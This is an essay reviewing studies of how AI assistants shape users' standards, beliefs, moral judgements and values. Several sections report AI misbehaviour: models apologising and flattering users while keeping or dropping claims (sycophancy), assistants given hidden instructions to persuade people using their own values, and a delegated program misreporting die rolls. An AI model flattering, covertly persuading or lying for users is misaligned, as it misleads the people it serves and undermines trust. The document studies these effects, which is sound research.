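The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. Assistants satisfied their own requirements more often than users' requirements (75% against 63%), mainly because they met 35% of their own in the same turn they introduced them. Without those cases, assistants satisfied 62% of their own requirements. When an assistant introduces requirements along with a draft that already meets them, the draft can easily look finished.

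AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with less supervision, contributed far fewer requirements than chat assistants in real logs.

| Share of requirements created by the AI | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. Their method, CoTrace, can't fully support this because it counts only requirements that someone states in the conversation. If an agent books the cheapest hotel without comment, it has applied a criterion that CoTrace doesn't record. The simulations also suggest that the count depends on what agents say. Requiring the AI to send a message before using a tool was enough to raise its share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. When agents were free to stay silent, most of their messages reported what they had already done.

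When a chat assistant says "I'll keep walks under ten minutes," the user can reject that standard or adopt it and use it again. If an agent works silently and returns only a result, the user may defer to its standard without learning what it was.

### What users believe they contributed

Kim and colleagues also had ten people plan trips, once with a language model and once with another person. Participants rated their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5, looked at a CoTrace analysis of the conversation, and rated the contributions again.

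Participants' ratings of how much of the work they had carried out changed the most, falling by an average of 1.8 points. Their ratings of the assistant's role in setting goals moved by an average of 1.6 points, but in both directions, so the net change was a fall of only 0.4. By CoTrace's measure, participants had misjudged that role but had not generally underestimated it, and some had overestimated it.

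Nine of the ten participants said the analysis showed them something they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another decided to write more specific prompts, which suggests that such a display could help users keep their own standards. The sample is tiny, though, and participants may have adjusted their ratings to match the numbers on the screen.

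Influence was also less visible with the model than with a human partner. It was indirect in 25% of the influential messages with the model, compared with 15% when people planned with each other. Two people planning a trip tend to acknowledge a suggestion and settle it within a few turns. None of these logs cover users' next trips, so they can't show whether a rest stop after lunch became a lasting criterion or only suited that day.

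### Standards that change while reading

People revise their standards even when judging a model's work is their whole task. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine professionals who build software with language models. A model extracted names from 100 tweets, and the professionals marked its outputs as good or bad and used a tool that turned their criteria into automatic tests.

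The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered many of those criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output that included a word that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often such words appeared, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns.

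Such revision can be a way of learning. One participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag symbol, as in "#Nike", while others gave just "Nike", and had to decide which was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. People looking for a flat learn in the same way when they visit a dark one and realize how much they care about light. They can then use this criterion to judge other flats, including ones unrelated to the first.

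The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The participants may have realised that the list could serve its purpose with a stray word in it, which would mean the stricter rule was a mistake. Or they may have lowered the standard because the model couldn't meet it. In the first case, they would apply the relaxed rule to a list made by a human assistant too.

The tool also suggested criteria, which GPT-4 generated from the task instructions. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well these matched what they wanted. One had expected fewer than the seven suggested, but after deleting some, found nothing to add. Perhaps GPT-4 guessed what participants already had in mind. They may instead have decided what they wanted partly by reading the list, as the theory of constructed preference suggests. We can't tell which from this study, since most participants did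 not write down their own criteria first.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and maths teaching to write criteria for a model's answer, first after reading only the question and again after reading the answer. Five language models did the same. The criteria changed between the two stages and also converged. After seeing the answer, all three groups wrote criteria about features explicitly present in it. The researchers warn that such criteria can fit a flawed answer too closely.

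Still, experts wrote new criteria in response to errors in a draft, and ordinary users did so in response to gaps. The language models did neither. Experts also wrote many of their most useful criteria from the question alone, such as ones meant to prevent misconceptions. A user who knows the subject can therefore judge a draft by criteria it doesn't bring to mind, while someone planning a diet for the first time is more likely to judge the plan by what it mentions.

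### Arguing from the user's own values

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested an assistant that promoted a particular result, unlike the assistants in the studies above. The researchers asked 240 US adults with investing experience to rank three real but anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. The evidence could support any order. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in rotation, regardless of the participant's own. Participants did not know this until afterwards.

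Every conversation followed the same script. The assistant presented its ranking, defended its first choice, and compared the companies in pairs. It then restated the ranking in terms of three criteria (current finances, long-term growth and how concentrated the risks were) and summed up. For half of the participants, it also tied its arguments to the circumstances and values they had reported in a questionnaire. A participant's occupation and strongest value determined which criterion the assistant put first. It might say, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

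This kind of personalisation raised the share of participants who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the assistant's ranking. Matching the assistant's tone to the participant's personality, tested separately, had no reliable effect. The study had no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. But the assigned rankings were unrelated to the participants' views, so such changes would not have brought people closer to the assistant's ranking on average.

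Since any ranking could be paired with any participant, the assistant could use the same value to argue for opposite conclusions. It might tell one participant who cared about security that this favoured company A, and tell another with the same priorities that it favoured company C. To change a participant's ranking, the assistant only had to explain how a broad value they already held supported a particular choice, a connection people seldom work out in advance.

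Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, but these ratings moved towards the assistant's ranking by about the same amount with personal arguments (27.6 points) as without them (27.4). The personal arguments may therefore have influenced close choices between companies more than how much participants wanted to invest.

Participants noticed the personalisation and said the assistant had influenced them more, but their ratings of its correctness, trustworthiness and intelligence were not detectably higher than other participants' ratings. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings to detect this kind of influence would have missed it.

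Participants ranked the same three companies both times, so the experiment can't show whether they gave the criteria new weights or only changed their beliefs about the companies.

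## What counts as true, and when a person knows enough to answer

Criteria and beliefs are just as hard to separate when people judge whether a claim is true. The tenant who believes a listing's "25 minutes to the centre" may see the listing as strong evidence, or she may need little evidence to believe something. An assistant could make a claim seem better supported, or it could lead her to accept claims on less evidence.

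### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence. It assumes that each claim seems more or less convincing, that true claims seem more convincing on average, and that the two kinds overlap. A person accepts every claim that seems convincing enough to pass a threshold, called the *response criterion*. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. *Sensitivity* is how well the person tells the two apart. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception, gives the usual formulas, where H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate:

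d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means better sensitivity, and a higher c means more caution.

Suppose the tenant judges 100 true and 100 false claims from listings. She accepts 50 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.5. After a month with an assistant, she accepts 84 true claims and 50 false ones. Her d′ is still 1, so she tells true claims from false ones as well as before. Her c has fallen to −0.5 because she now accepts more of both.

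She could have produced exactly the same numbers by lowering her threshold by one standard deviation, or by keeping it the same while every claim, true or false, seemed one standard deviation more convincing. Because c measures the threshold's position relative to the evidence, it can't show which of the two moved. Witt, Taylor and colleagues make this argument about perception in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*.

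An experiment's design can make one explanation much more likely. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants had a criterion (c) of −0.13 when told to focus on finding targets and 0.73 when told to avoid false alarms, with similar sensitivity in both conditions. The instructions changed which mistakes people tried to avoid, and there is no reason they would make the targets look fainter, so people's threshold for reporting a target probably moved.

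### The option of not answering

The tenant in this example accepts or rejects every claim, but people can also say "I don't know". Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) extended the theory to cover this in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*. In their model, a person finds the best answer they can, estimates the probability that it is right, and gives the answer only if that probability reaches a threshold.

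The threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *l*, and declining earns nothing. Answering then pays on average if the probability of being right is above:

*l* / (*g* + *l*)

If the gain from a right answer equals the loss from a wrong one, people should answer when they are more than 50% sure. If the loss is nine times the gain, they should be more than 90% sure before answering. If there is no loss, any guess is worth making.

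Declining to answer when unsure makes the answers a person does give more reliable, but it also means withholding some right ones. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated someone who would get half of the questions right if forced to answer them all, and whose confidence was evenly spread and perfectly matched to the chance of being right. In the simulation, answering only when at least 50% confident raised the share of given answers that were right from 50% to 75%, but lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 50% to 41%. Declining improves accuracy only if people are more confident when they are right. Someone equally sure of right and wrong answers doesn't become more accurate by holding some back, which is a problem for anyone whose confidence comes from an assistant that always sounds sure.

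### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. They wanted to rule out good answers from the AI as the reason people stopped declining.

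In the first experiment, 314 people either had no AI or could put each question to the model. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 people and used answers stored in advance. This time the rates were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The third experiment (812 people) also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question. The fourth (843 people) dropped the ratings and displayed the payment rule with every question. In the fifth (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically.

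| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The researchers predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect. In the third experiment, money had no detectable effect on declining. In the fourth, it raised declining by 9 points without AI and by 6 points with it, so AI did not noticeably weaken the effect. Money also led people to ask the AI less often. In the fourth experiment, they asked it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. People with AI got more answers right when money was at stake.

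Unsolicited advice had as large an effect as advice people requested, so the choice to ask can't be the only reason people stopped declining to answer.

When no money was at stake, people with AI gave more answers than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up a right answer, or the chance of one, for the AI's wrong one. By the paper's scoring list, at least two of the AI's 18 stored answers (a green turtle and a mainly white uniform) were close enough to count as correct. Someone who copied every answer could therefore score about 11%, roughly what people with AI scored without money at stake.

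Wrong answers also cost money. Under the third experiment's payment rule, the average person without AI would lose about 7 cents over the six questions, and the average person with AI would lose about 38 cents.

### Did the threshold fall?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence data fit at least as well with people becoming more confident while their threshold stays the same. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when people had AI. Someone who always needed to be 50% sure before answering would often say "I don't know" when their confidence was around 30, but seldom when it was around 76.

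Most people's thresholds were probably well below 50, since those without AI declined only 17% of the questions despite their low confidence. Thresholds that low aren't unusual. In *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the left middle frontal gyrus*, people's average confidence was about 35 for the answers they gave and 10 for those they withheld.

A low threshold makes the second explanation easier to accept. Suppose confidence without AI follows a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. With a threshold of 11, people would decline 17% of the time. If AI moves the whole curve up to an average of 76, people with the same threshold would decline less than 0.1% of the time. People with AI actually declined 1.4% of the time, so the fall in declining is not evidence that the threshold dropped. The calculation is rough because the real scale stops at 0 and 100, and it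 doesn't prove that the threshold stayed the same.

When no money was at stake, people had no financial reason to decline to answer. With money at stake, the best confidence threshold for answering was 50%, and people with AI had an average confidence of 73.5. Given that confidence, answering was usually the right choice. Their mistake was overconfidence, since only 17% of their answers were right.

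Even that confidence may have been reasonable. Participants had no way to know that the AI's advice was usually wrong, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue from those errors that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, these models were often right on all but the hardest. Participants used to such models could fairly have expected an AI to know about films, and been mistaken about this particular one. They may instead have treated any fluent answer as strong evidence, whatever its source, which would be a poor rule and therefore a matter of criteria. A confidence rating can't distinguish these two explanations.

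Only the third experiment measured confidence, and it was also the one in which people without AI declined to answer least often. The researchers suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes other evidence that giving such ratings can change how people respond.

### How to measure the threshold

A memory experiment shows how to separate the two explanations. In *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction*, Beaman, Hanczakowski and Jones (2014) had 42 students learn pairs of words, either in silence or with recorded speech playing in their headphones. In the tests, students saw two pairs and either picked the one they recognised or answered "don't know". They then had to pick one, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in it. For each condition, the researchers found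 the confidence level that best separated the answers students had given from those they had withheld.

Distraction raised the rate of "don't know" answers by 6 to 8 percentage points, depending on the test. It also lowered the students' confidence, but their estimated threshold for answering stayed at about 65 to 68% confidence in every condition. They withheld more answers because they felt less sure. AI may have done the reverse to people answering the film questions.

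Researchers could use the same three steps with people who have an AI and people who don't. If AI lowers the threshold for answering, people with AI will give answers they are only 30% sure of, while people without it will withhold them. If AI only makes the evidence seem stronger, both groups will treat answers they are 30% sure of the same way, but the AI group will have fewer such answers.

People with AI so rarely decline to answer that their threshold for answering is hard to estimate. Beaman and colleagues couldn't estimate one for students who gave or withheld every answer. A larger penalty for mistakes would help, as would an AI that sometimes expresses uncertainty. To find out whether people had adopted a lower threshold, researchers would also have to measure it on later questions answered without the AI. None of the five film experiments included such questions.

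### Keeping the verdict or keeping the check

A threshold determines how much evidence a person needs, while a rule of evidence determines what counts as evidence for a claim. A user can accept an assistant's verdict on a claim without learning the rule behind it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a sports drink improves performance in adults who don't exercise regularly. The only trial tested trained athletes, so the right verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. That verdict applies only to the drink, but a user who learns to check whether the people in a study resemble the people in the claim can also use that check on claims about a diet or a reading app.

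The theory covers practice in which people judge claims with an AI assistant and then always read a correct explanation from another source. In a *verdict task*, they say whether the evidence supports the claim, and can copy the assistant's verdict. In a *flip task*, they say which change to the study would alter the right verdict. For the sports drink, the answer is to run the trial in adults who don't exercise regularly. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain this answer, so people have to do the check themselves.

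Trattner's model starts with how reliable the assistant seems:

ρ̂ = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability a user has been told to expect, κ is how many verdicts that figure counts for in the user's judgment, and m is the number of right verdicts among the n the user has seen. Suppose a user hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time and gives this the weight of ten verdicts. If the next 20 verdicts are all right, the perceived reliability rises to (8 + 20)/30, or 93%.

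Perceived reliability then affects the probability q that the user checks the evidence:

q = T + (1 − T) h(ρ̂)

T is 1 for a task that requires the check and 0 for one that people can copy. The function h falls as the assistant seems more reliable and as checking takes more effort, and it rises with people's confidence in their own judgement.

Each check strengthens the user's memory of the rule by one unit, even if the user gets the answer wrong. Reading the explanation without checking adds only a fraction of a unit, ε. The memory fades, but it lasts longer if the checks are spread out. A stronger memory makes the user more likely to recognise, months later, that the rule applies to a new claim, and to judge that claim correctly without the assistant.

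In the strict version of the theory, people learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. This leads to what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, in which people may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes. Even telling people that an assistant sometimes errs should help them learn, but only when they could otherwise copy its answers. In a flip task they already have to check, so the warning should make no difference.

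The theory also predicts that extra effort won't help unless it includes the check. The benefits should be limited to the rules people practised, and shouldn't come from rejecting more claims overall. A record of when each person checked should predict which claims they later misjudge, whatever kind of practice they had.

Trattner simulated users practicing on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and taking a test 90 days later, under 1,000 sets of assumptions. The table shows how often the users checked, on average, and the median gain in later accuracy compared with copying from an assistant they believed was always right.

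| Practice | Claims checked | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict task, assistant said to be always right | 16% | — |
| Verdict task, assistant said to err but always right | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Verdict task, assistant that does err | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Flip task, assistant said to be always right | 100% | 5.8 points |

The order of these results follows from the assumptions, but their size varied widely. The gain from the flip task, for example, ranged from 1.3 to 13.9 points across the middle 80% of simulations.

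Nobody has yet tested the theory on people, and some of its assumptions may be wrong. If people learn as much from reading an explanation as from checking, all the gains disappear. Trattner concedes that this is most likely for beginners, who learn well from worked examples. Doubt might also make people check more thoroughly, so that a warning would help even in a flip task. That effect would be hard to detect, because even if doubt doubled what people learned from each check, the simulated gain would be only 0.9 points, and an experiment would need about 530 people per condition just to rule out a difference of 2 points.

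The theory also doesn't explain how people decide which rule applies to an unfamiliar claim, and it leaves out everyday use, in which an independent explanation rarely follows. Trattner cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina that are closer to ordinary chat. People judging the nutrients in meals learned from an AI's explanations when the AI made no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw a recommendation and explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right.

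In ordinary chat, the assistant usually supplies the rule for judging a claim as well as the verdict. If the assistant treats any claim with a study behind it as proven, a user who practises applying that rule will learn it more thoroughly than one who copies the verdicts. The user who copies will make the assistant's mistakes only while using the assistant.

### When the user disagrees

When a user rejects an assistant's answer, one side's standard of proof has to prevail. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. They then challenged the answers with prepared replies that offered no new evidence and ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". One of the 14 models, Llama 3.3 70B, then classified all 32,340 responses, including its own.

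The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of responses, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. On factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were correct, so the models rarely had a mistake to fix.

However, the models seldom told users they were wrong. In 85% of responses, the model apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them, while it pushed back in only 2.3%. About a third of responses included an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the model's original claim. One model, told that its date for the fall of the Berlin Wall seemed incorrect, agreed with the user, apologised for the error and repeated the same date. Studies of *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, often look only at whether a model changes its answer. Alnasser and colleagues point out that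 users may take an apology for a correction even when the model has not reconsidered anything.

The effect of a challenge depended on what it attacked. When users called a piece of advice baseless, models kept it 9.4 points more often than average. When users said the model wasn't qualified to give it, models kept it 6.7 points less often than average. Models also referred some questions to a third party, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 57% of responses about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but only 6% about facts. Dropping a claim may be sensible in such cases. For example, a model that has suggested a painkiller for frequent migraines may do better to recommend a doctor.

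Models differed greatly in how often they gave way. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of responses and a small DeepSeek model in 40%, but more capable models were not consistently firmer. A user who argues with two assistants over the same evidence may therefore persuade only one.

These figures cover only a single challenge in fixed wording, put to models without web search. The labels are also uncertain. Two human coders agreed on what happened to the claim in only 69% of a sample, mostly because they found it hard to tell a softened claim from an unchanged one. No real users took part, so the study can't show whether people accept a model's standard of proof after losing an argument to it.

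The results show why asking "are you sure?" is a poor way to check an answer. The model may drop a correct claim under pressure, or defend a wrong one with more of its own reasoning. An *independent check* tests an answer by standards that did not come from the assistant. A named source makes that easier because the user can look it up, but the models named one in only 12% of their responses to a challenge and relied on reasoning alone in 56%.

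## What counts as right and what matters most

A named source can settle when a train leaves, but not whether it would be wrong to miss a friend's wedding for a work trip. Asking an assistant about the wedding may change someone's verdict, so that they now believe it is fine to miss it. It may also change how they rank their values, so that career counts for more against friendship than it did before. An assistant can also affect what they treat as permissible. Someone who would never lie to the friend themselves might ask the assistant to "get me out of it nicely" and accept a message saying they have flu.

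Decision criteria include weights, such as a ranking of values, and limits, such as a rule against lying to friends. Researchers have measured changes in verdicts, weights and limits, but rarely in the same experiment.

### Following moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether people follow a chatbot that has no settled position. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

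The researchers then showed one of these answers to US residents who faced the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a switch can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

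The advice changed verdicts in both versions. In the bridge version, among people who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour, compared with 25% after advice against. These results cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had paid little attention were probably less influenced, so the effect on everyone who read the advice may be smaller.

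80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Accurate answers could have given a similar figure, so it doesn't show that participants were in denial. In the bridge dilemma, the gap between 63% and 25% means that ChatGPT's advice determined the verdict of at least 38% of people. By chance, about half of them would have read advice that matched what they would have decided anyway, so the advice changed the judgement of roughly 19% of people.

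There is better evidence that people misjudged the advice's influence. When people said what they would have judged without the advice, their answers still leaned towards the advice they had read, in both versions of the dilemma. If those whose minds were changed by the advice had recognised its effect, these answers would not have depended on which advice they read.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether people follow a chatbot because of its arguments. They gave the bridge dilemma to 1,269 people and removed the reasons from half of the advice, leaving only the recommendation.

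| Source and form of advice | Approved of pushing after advice in favour | Approved of pushing after advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

The reasons given for the advice made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that a moral dilemma is a burden and that any advice offers an easy escape.

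These results suggest that participants deferred to an answer more than they adopted a criterion. Accepting the argument that five lives outweigh one gives someone a rule they can apply to other cases, such as a shortage of hospital beds, but they don't need a rule if they only want to be rid of the question. However, participants judged only one case, and some may have inferred the rule from a recommendation given without an argument. The trolley problem is also an unusual test, since few people have a practised answer to it. By the time of the second paper, ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side.

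*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced both moral and non-moral decisions about as much as an expert's did. The advice had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed both advisers more, but their trust in AI made no difference.

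### Five minutes of persuasion

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about lasting moral influence. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong to judge eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved.

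After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating. If they had rated an act above 5, the chatbot brought up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If they had rated it below 5, the chatbot stressed foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. After rating the other four acts, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time two weeks later.

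| Average immorality rating | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chat about a neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing acts that had started on the same side of the scale. During the five-minute chat, ratings changed for the acts that people discussed but not for the others, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect.

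The evidence for the later effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 also fell, which narrowed the difference. The check compares the second ratings with the third. Comparing the first ratings with the third would show how much of the chatbot's influence remained, but the paper does not report this comparison for acts matched in this way.

Thinking about an act for five minutes might also make people's views more moderate, even without persuasion. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because participants who didn't discuss the act talked about pets instead. Having the chatbot sometimes argue for a more extreme rating would help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of reflection.

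Even if persuasion caused the whole change and the change lasted, the study showed only that verdicts changed. Participants rated the same eight acts each time and never answered a questionnaire about their values. Someone who became more lenient towards the manager may have started to give family loyalty more weight, which would be a change of values. They may instead have come to believe that the manager was under pressure, which is a belief about the case, or just remembered the rating they gave last time. If they now gave family loyalty more weight, they should also be more lenient towards a football coach who picks his own daughter for the team.

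The punishment ratings give little evidence that people's values changed. Arguments for leniency did not reliably reduce the punishment people thought an act deserved, and arguments for strictness reliably raised it only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that they instructed the chatbot to target judgements of immorality, and that people judge punishment separately. But someone who had come to take favouritism less seriously in general would probably want to punish it less too.

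### Which values come first

Rahman and colleagues, whose assistants gave no recommendations, used a values questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The questionnaire describes people with different priorities, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a scale from 1 to 6.

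The theory combines the values into four groups. The two with a personal focus are *openness to change* (OC), which covers independence and new experiences, and *self-enhancement* (SE), which covers achievement and power. The two with a social focus are *conservation* (CO), which covers security and tradition, and *self-transcendence* (ST), which covers concern for other people and the wider world.

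Someone who gives every description a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives every one a 3. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average rating before they calculated the score:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

The multipliers are the numbers of questions about each group. A score of zero means a person gives personal and social values equal weight, and a positive score means they give personal values more weight.

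The 200 participants each advised the writers of three real posts from Reddit, an online forum. One writer had been offered a better job in another city. Another, an 18-year-old, wanted to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third, a 23-year-old who helped to care for a younger sibling, had signed a lease on a place two hours away. After advising each writer, participants answered a different third of the questionnaire.

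AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, 50 with each. They sent at least five messages or talked for ten minutes. The assistants' instructions, which named no values, were to act as a "thinking partner" and never say what to recommend. The other 50 participants read a fixed text compiled from the output of the same three models.

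Compared with this control group, participants who used ChatGPT moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points, Claude users by 0.38 and Gemini users by 0.31. These are effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations. On average, all three groups favoured social values at the start and slightly favoured personal ones afterwards. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, as participants rated achievement and power higher but did not report caring much less about other people.

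By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, none of these groups differed detectably from the control group. The difference shrank partly because the effect of the conversations wore off, with scores in the three conversation groups falling by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and partly because the control group's score rose by another 0.11. Some movement towards personal focus therefore seems to have come from the sequence of tasks.

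A temporary shift in priorities can still matter if someone makes a decision before it fades. A person who accepts a job in another city while ambition is on their mind may have signed the contract by the time their usual priorities return. Rahman and colleagues make a similar point about the values that are active during a judgement, but they did not score which option participants recommended, so their experiment doesn't show whether the change in priorities affected the recommendations.

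The conversations did affect what participants wrote. Their advice shared more words and ideas with their own assistant's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The advice did not become detectably more similar across participants, and those who rated the assistant more favourably did not shift significantly more.

### What the control group rules out

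The control group faced the same dilemmas, wrote advice, answered the same questions and saw AI-written text in the same chat window. Something about having a conversation must therefore explain why the conversation groups moved further.

But the design can't separate the effects of several differences between having a conversation and reading the fixed text. Participants who had a conversation typically spent 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma. They also had to put their own thoughts into words and could hear new considerations, whereas the fixed text only restated what was already in the post. No group worked through the second dilemma without any AI, so the study can't show whether talking with a friend or writing in a notebook for ten minutes would have had the same effect.

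This affects whose priorities the weights reflect. If typing out their reasons made participants think more about ambition, the priorities were their own and the assistant only prompted them. If the assistants dwelt on career and achievement, participants may have picked up the assistants' priorities. Rahman and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, because earlier studies found that commercial models tend to express Western, individualistic values. They also note that all three models shifted people in the same direction, but the conversation format could also explain this, since it was the same for all three. An experiment could test the two explanations by having some people write out their thoughts alone for the same length of time, and by instructing some assistants to dwell on social considerations.

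### Limits that nobody states

A person can hand over a limit on their own conduct without changing any of their views. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents and the most dishonest one earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to report for them.

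| How people reported | What they had to specify | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Each number | 95% |
| Program with explicit rules | Which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Program trained on examples | One of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Program with a goal | A setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

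This first experiment had 597 participants. In a second, with 801, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically.

A person who wants to cheat using explicit rules has to enter something like "when the die shows 1, report 6". If they can set a goal instead, they turn a dial towards profit and the program works out which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction makes it easier for them to keep seeing themselves as honest, because they can profit from a lie without spelling it out.

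In the model of a choice used for the flats, the dial sets only how much weight profit gets against accuracy. It doesn't set a limit such as "never report a number I didn't roll". If the user states no limit, the program applies whatever limits its designers built in, and this one had none against lying. The user may still believe that lying is unacceptable, but that belief doesn't affect what the program does. Similarly, someone who asks an assistant to get them out of a wedding leaves the assistant to decide whether it may invent an illness.

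This is not criterion adoption, since the user's own standard may be unchanged. It could lead to adoption if the user got used to the results, but these experiments did not test that.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted every setting except "maximize accuracy" as at least partly dishonest. Someone who moved it by one notch may not have pictured a false report. The drop from 95% to 75% is easier to interpret, because people who used explicit rules had to choose each false number. Delegating still made them less honest, which the researchers had not expected.

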